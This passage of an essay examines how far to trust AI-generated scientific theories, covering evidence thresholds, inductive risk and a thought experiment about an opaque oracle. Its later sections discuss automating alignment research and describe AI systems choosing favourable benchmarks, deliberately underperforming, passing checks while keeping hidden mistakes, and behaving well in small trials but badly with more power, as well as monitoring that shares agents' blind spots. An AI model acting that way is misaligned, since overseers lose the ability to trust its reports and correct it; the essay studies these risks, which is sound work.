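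Mo proposes that research software should automatically record what AI agents do, including their prompts, outputs and decisions. She cites Luo et al. (2025), a different group from the one behind BrainBench, who examined two open-source AI research systems. They found that faults such as choosing favourable benchmarks were easy to miss in the final papers, and that detecting them required the logs and code. Readers could use a log to check whether a model really tried six other approaches, but not whether the approach it chose was right.

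Mo also wants a named person to take responsibility for checking each AI contribution. If that person understands the theory, colleagues can question them as they would any other author. If nobody understands it, the person can only vouch for how they used the system.

### The feeling of understanding

People can also believe that they understand a theory when they don't. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that trusting AI could encourage three illusions:

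- In the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand something more deeply than they do.
- In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are exploring all testable hypotheses but explore only those that AI tools can test.
- In the illusion of objectivity, they think AI has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, although it reflects its training data and developers.

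Messeri and Crockett argue that more sophisticated models will not remove these illusions, and that the risks may grow as AI becomes more convincingly human-like. They do not show how often scientists fall for the illusions.

The illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something, could affect how much they trust an untested theory. A physicist might read an AI system's clear explanation and count the feeling that the theory makes sense as evidence for it. But wrong theories can also make sense, as Nordström's theory of gravity did, and his was mathematically simpler than Einstein's. To test for the illusion, someone could describe a new situation and ask the physicist what the theory implies before anyone does the calculation. A correct answer would show that the physicist understands the theory, but not that the theory is true.

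Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he considers this unacceptable, because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. His objection is about the purpose of physics and is not a reason to think such a solution would be false. An engineer might be happy to use one.

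Krenn hopes that new tools, perhaps also based on AI, will break these solutions into manageable pieces. The pieces would have to be chosen well, because the Riemann proof already consists of small steps and Kontorovich said he did not understand it yet. Mathematicians want to know the main ideas and why they work, which a list of valid steps may not reveal.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

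According to 72news.ru, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed in 2018 that popular methods of interpreting neural networks did not explain how the networks work. She later decided to teach people part of a network's knowledge instead of describing the whole network. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study Kim worked on, tested this approach with AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

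The researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity z that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every move they compared. They reversed the inequality for plans meant to avoid something. Many directions can satisfy this condition, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to leave out irrelevant activity. Each direction was a candidate for a concept behind AlphaZero's plan.

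The researchers then removed concepts that would be hard to teach. For each concept, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it found the final version's moves in new ones. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games were not consistently better at describing them than patterns from human games. At these rates, about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive.

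Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table's counts of right answers are calculated from the percentages that Schut and colleagues report.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Right before training | Right after training |
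|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |
| All | 52 | 13 (25%) | 24 (46%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could drive it away, because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king and made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's bishop ended up. After seeing the solution, they explained in chess terms why provoking the pawn was clever. In the puzzles on this concept, the grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four and two in the next four.

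These results suggest that strong players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but the study had only four players, and one of them accounted for nearly half of the total improvement. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the scores may also have risen because the second set of puzzles was easier or because the players had become used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and they describe another concept that one grandmaster apparently failed to learn. The experiment also provides little evidence about the many concepts that the researchers had already removed.

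Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably want to explain their methods fully to colleagues. Matching AlphaZero's move is also a reasonable standard in chess because AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games, but there is no such evidence for an untestable theory. Physicists could learn to reason like an AI system about quantum gravity and give the same answers, but if the system's theory were false, they would only have learned its mistakes.

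### An oracle with 1,000 right answers

Suppose an oracle has answered 1,000 testable scientific questions, all correctly. Someone then asks what happens at the centre of a black hole, and it prints a law with a billion coefficients. Nobody can understand the law, and no experiment can test it.

Laplace's rule gives the law a 99.9% chance of being right, but only if the new question is like the earlier ones. The oracle may have found principles that hold everywhere, or it may have learned patterns that hold only under conditions people can measure. Its 1,000 right answers would be expected in either case, so they are not evidence for one over the other.

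Suppose a reader gives the first explanation a 30% chance. The reader thinks the law is 99.9% likely to be right under that explanation and 1% likely under the other. The reader's credence in the law should then be

0.3 × 0.999 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307

A million more right answers to ordinary testable questions would leave it at about 31%.

Correct answers to harder questions could raise the reader's credence in the law. Two of the oracle's answers might have concerned things that seemed impossible to test at the time, as neutrinos did in 1934, until new instruments showed that both answers were right. If an oracle that had learned only the limited patterns would get each such question right 20% of the time, getting both right has a likelihood ratio of about 25, which would raise the reader's credence to about 91%. Even this may be too high, because those two questions eventually became testable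 and the one about the black hole may not.

A person who believes the law without understanding it believes only that whatever it states is true, as someone might believe a letter in a language they can't read because they trust its author. They couldn't work out what the law predicts or notice that it contradicts another of their beliefs. Computers could help. If the oracle wrote the law in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, it could also prove that the law reduces to Einstein's equations when gravity is weak. People could read and use that conclusion without understanding the law. But the proof wouldn't show that the law is true, because many false laws would also reduce to Einstein's equations.

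Under Duede's argument, the law would be an idea that still needs justification and may never get it. A reliabilist would need evidence that the oracle is reliable on questions like this one, and its 1,000 answers do not provide that evidence. Zakharova distinguishes AlphaFold from an oracle partly because the rest of science continuously corrects AlphaFold's errors, but errors in the law are not corrected this way. Krenn would presumably not accept the law as physics even if it were right.

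If the oracle had printed a one-line equation instead, its record would still justify a credence of only about 31%. But physicists could look for contradictions in the equation, derive its consequences themselves and check whether it answers the question they meant to ask. If the equation passed one check with a likelihood ratio of 3, their credence would rise to 57%. They might also find a mistake that the oracle's 1,000 right answers gave them no reason to suspect.

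## How much evidence is enough for which use

A 57% credence in the oracle's one-line equation is plenty for some uses and far too little for others. The credence people need depends on what they would gain by relying on the theory if it is right and lose if it is wrong.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the credence, B the gain if the theory is right and L the loss if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is better on average than doing nothing if

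p × B > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L ÷ (B + L)

Suppose acting on a theory produces a loss L if the theory is wrong and a gain B if it is right. Acting is then worthwhile when the theory's chance of being right is above L ÷ (L + B). For a cheap laboratory test, L might be 1 and B 99, so the test is worth running on any theory with more than a 1% chance of being right. For an irreversible deployment, such as releasing a genetically modified insect into the wild, L might be 9 and B 1, which gives a threshold of 90%.

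In the earlier example, 10 of the 210 candidate theories that passed a consistency check were right, which gives odds of 1 to 20. Those odds are good enough for the cheap test, but the deployment requires odds of 9 to 1, so it would take further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 180. If L is 999 times B, the threshold rises to 99.9%. By the rule of three, a system would need about 3,000 successes in a row on similar claims before its track record alone could show that level of reliability.

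The threshold can be low even when a use could harm people. If patients will almost certainly die without treatment, an untested drug might have a B of 9 and an L of 1, so a chance above 10% that it works would justify trying it.

Someone using a theory needs to be confident only in the parts they rely on. For example, a spacecraft team could use Chandrasekaran's theory to calculate orbits wherever it reduces to Einstein's equations, even if the theory is wrong about quantum gravity. But people can still make mistakes when applying a correct theory. Cornelio and colleagues note that NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mix-up between imperial and metric units.

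### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk makes ethics part of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

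Letting a theory's use determine how much evidence is enough seems to let values influence belief, as if a company that would profit from a theory had a reason to think it true. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough for a vet to use on animals but not for a doctor to give to children, so no single verdict could suit both.

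Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%. This is unconvincing, because people can state how confident they are without first accepting a hypothesis about their confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. An adviser can have a private credence without making a value judgement, but if she has to choose between "likely" and "very likely" in a report, she has to consider which misunderstanding would do more harm.

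Values can also matter before anyone calculates a probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. In a borderline case, someone has to decide whether to risk calling a harmless growth cancerous or missing a cancer. Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values may influence how much evidence a scientist asks for, but may not replace evidence.

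The threshold formula is consistent with this limit, because values determine B and L while evidence determines p. Jeffrey's advice also suits AI systems, because a calibrated probability would be useful whether the user wants to run a cheap test or treat a patient. If a system only labels a hypothesis "supported", its developers have chosen a threshold without knowing which of these the user plans to do.

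### The economics of pursuit

A theory does not become more likely to be true when it becomes cheaper to test, but it does become more worth testing. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, measure how worthwhile it is to pursue an idea as

expected epistemic value − expected practical cost

The first term averages over three outcomes, in which scientists accept the theory, reject it or remain undecided. Rejecting a theory can also be valuable. If rejecting it after the cheap laboratory test is worth 0.5, the loss when the theory is wrong falls from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.5%. If rejecting it is worth more than the test costs, the test is worth running however improbable the theory is.

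Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also consider what happens when a tool like AlphaFold makes some ideas much cheaper to pursue than others. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 10 and a hundred ideas that each cost 10. The best idea has an expected value of 20 and the others 12, so the laboratory should choose the best one. If a new tool cuts the cost of the others to 1, the same budget pays for ten of them, with a total expected value of 120. The laboratory should now postpone the best idea, even though its credence in each idea hasn't changed.

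Scientists may overestimate how worthwhile an idea is because AI makes it quick and easy to explore. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call this an illusion of pursuitworthiness. For a few cents, a model might produce a hypothesis that takes a biologist six months to test, and the six months are what matter. They quote the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained long before AI that hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood" and that verifying each one is very costly.

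### A ladder of uses

The table applies the threshold to four uses of a theory. The values of L and B are only examples, and anyone using the table should replace them with their own.

| Use | L and B | Credence needed | Least evidence | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | 1 and 99 | 1% | Agreement with known results, and a prediction that someone can measure | Whoever ran the AI system, with the number of candidates they discarded |
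| Building further theory | 1 and 19 | 5% | A full list of assumptions, and a fresh derivation of the main results | Specialists who did not work on the theory |
| Spending heavily | 1 and 1 | 50% | A successful novel prediction, or a complete track record on similar claims | A laboratory with no stake in the outcome |
| Acting where error harms people | 9 and 1 | 90% | Repeated direct tests of the consequence people will rely on, in realistic conditions | Independent investigators, with a regulator to judge their results |

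Chandrasekaran's preprint does not meet the first standard, because it makes no measurable prediction yet. It could still meet the second if specialists resolved Oppenheim's objections. Even less evidence is needed to justify trying to resolve them, since the attempt would take only some specialists' time and would be useful whatever the result.

Building on an untested theory is risky because people can forget that it is untested. If a theory has a 5% chance of being right, a second theory that depends on it has at most a 5% chance too. If the second would have a 50% chance were the first one right, its overall chance is 2.5%. Two hundred papers that build on the first theory would make it look established without adding any evidence for it. Authors can reduce this risk by stating their results as conditional on the theory.

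Heavy spending on a theory can be justified even when scientists think it is less than 50% likely to be true. A new particle collider costs billions, but it tests the theory, and physicists learn something even if the theory is wrong. A company that builds a factory to make a predicted material gets no comparable benefit if the material turns out not to exist.

When people could be harmed, the developer should normally pay for the tests but should not choose who runs them or which results to publish. The A-Lab's assessment of its own results took more than two years to correct, and a similar delay would be much more serious for a drug.

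### When waiting is better

Even a credence above the threshold may not justify acting immediately. If someone has a credence of 95% in the theory behind the irreversible deployment, acting now is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, on average. With a perfect test, they could act only if the theory was right, which is worth 0.95 on average. The test therefore adds 0.45, which decision theorists call the value of information. They should wait for the test if the combined loss from testing and delay is less than that.

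Information is valuable in this sense only if it could change what someone does. At a credence of 50%, nobody should go ahead with the deployment untested. If 95% of right theories and 5% of wrong ones would pass a test, a pass would raise the credence to 95%, and acting only after a pass would be worth 0.25 on average. If 80% of right theories and 20% of wrong ones would pass, a pass would raise the credence to only 80%. That is still too low for the deployment, so the test on its own would be worth nothing for this decision. Two independent tests of that strength could be worth running, because passing both would raise the credence to 94%.

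When physicists cannot test a system directly, an analogue experiment on another system that obeys similar equations may still help. Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 that black holes emit faint radiation, but the radiation from a black hole with the mass of the Sun would be far too cold to detect. In 1981 William Unruh showed that something similar should happen to sound in a fluid that flows faster than sound, and experimenters have since reported this effect in ultracold gases. Hawking's reasoning ignores what happens at very short distances, and the results support it because the effect seems to survive in a gas made of atoms. They are much weaker evidence about black holes, since nobody knows whether spacetime behaves like a gas at those distances.

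Astronomers can sometimes set limits that no laboratory could. Some ideas about quantum gravity imply that the speed of light depends slightly on its energy, and over billions of years even a tiny difference in speed would add up to a measurable delay. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a very energetic photon from an explosion more than 7 billion light years away, less than a second after the first light from the explosion arrived. This ruled out the simplest versions of the idea. It gave little support to theories that predict no difference in speed, because general relativity predicts none either.

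Scientists can also test a consequence of the same theory that is cheaper to check. If a drug prevents dementia by changing a certain protein, a small trial could show within months whether the protein changes. If it doesn't, the twenty-year trial is unnecessary. A positive result would justify the longer trial but not widespread use, because changing the protein might not prevent dementia. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

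### When the test comes too late

Waiting for a decisive test does not help if the test is the disaster people want to avoid. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers such a case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which asks whether AI could do much of the research that tries to ensure AI systems behave as people intend. Developers can try again if an AI's mistake ruins a training run, but they may not get a second chance if the mistake is in the argument that a very powerful system is safe to deploy.

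Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate tries to improve a number, such as a test score. In what he calls normal science, people can check ideas with experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, neither helps much, so people can only think and argue. Einstein's relativity introduced new concepts, but he would not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with calculations and observations. An untestable theory of quantum gravity falls between normal science and conceptual research, because physicists can check only its mathematics.

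Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that experiments can check, then using it to learn how far to trust AI on conceptual questions. For example, researchers could train a model on physics problems at difficulty level 1 and test it on level 2, as evidence about level 3, which they cannot grade. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce them with its help. He also wants better ways to detect deception by AI systems, and slower development of their capabilities to allow time for this work. He thinks the plan has a real chance of working, but calls failure "worryingly plausible".

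Some evidence now suggests that the first step can work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten measurable faults in smaller models, including deception and flattery. For every fault, the agents' best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. It beat the best human proposal for all seven faults that human researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because they could keep revising their methods and the winner was the best of about 150, while the human researchers could not revise theirs.

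AI systems still have room to improve at conceptual research. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, while the highest achievable score is probably about 91. Most of the score depends on how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of experts, and one researcher rated nearly all the arguments. A higher score would show closer agreement with those experts, who could be wrong. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of good conceptual work eventually and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do it.

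Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such plans could fail even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They point out that a system that learns to pass a check, such as human approval, still makes the mistakes that the check misses. Nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't. In Carlsmith's example, level 3 could differ from level 2 in the way that matters.

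Bowkis and colleagues also imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe, but all rely on the same assumption about how such systems behave. Suppose each paper has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they were independent, they would raise credence in the system's safety from 50% to 99.9%. But suppose the shared assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is. The credence is then

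0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.899

The risk is about 10% rather than 0.1%, and the credence is just below the 90% threshold for the irreversible deployment. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, L would be far more than nine times B.

A reader raises another difficulty in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong of Carlsmith's essay. People can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing a specific important idea, but not a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replies that, unless the system is deliberately underperforming, this resembles asking it for a better neural network design, a problem companies have strong incentives to solve. The reply is only partly convincing, because a company that misses a better design loses some efficiency, whereas one missing idea could make a safety argument worthless.

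When people cannot get the evidence in time, they can sometimes reduce the stakes. A small, reversible trial might have a B of 0.1 and an L of 0.1, which lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%. This works well for a new material or crop but is less reliable for an advanced AI system, which might behave well in a small trial and badly once it has more power. If people can neither get enough evidence nor reduce the stakes, the better choice under the formula is not to deploy it.

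### Keeping up with the flood

In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright recommends automating checks wherever possible, linking AI output more closely to established theory, improving benchmarks and keeping people involved where a decision needs scientific judgement. Cornelio and colleagues describe two systems that link AI output to theory. AI-Descartes finds formulas that fit the data, then uses a theorem prover to check whether they follow from known laws. AI-Hilbert uses the laws and the data together from the start. Both work only on certain kinds of problem in the physical sciences, and neither could confirm a theory that contradicts the accepted laws.

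Another proposal is to attach a machine-readable evidence record to every claim. For an AI-generated theory, the record could list its assumptions, the model that produced it, the date its training data ended, the number of candidates and drafts, and every check with its result. Some biologists have published single claims in a similar format, called nanopublications, since about 2010. If an experiment refuted an assumption, software could immediately find every theory that relied on it. Software could warn readers when several favourable checks all came from the same model. People or systems could fill in the records dishonestly, so outsiders would need to audit a random sample.

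Researchers can also preregister their predictions and methods by publishing them before they know the results. In the study of automated alignment research, each agent had to write a short paper about its method, and nobody could change the paper once testing began. A monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different from what the paper described. This stopped agents from inventing a justification after seeing their scores. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have shared the agents' blind spots.

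Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing how much people have to read. An AI agent would produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. Specialists could then examine the few studies closely. But if the original conclusions were wrong, a summary that predicted them perfectly would be wrong too.

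Under any of these proposals, a laboratory would still have to decide which claims its specialists should check. It could let software screen the thousands of hypotheses that need only a 1% chance of being right, and reserve its specialists for the few that someone wants to rely on to build a factory or treat patients.
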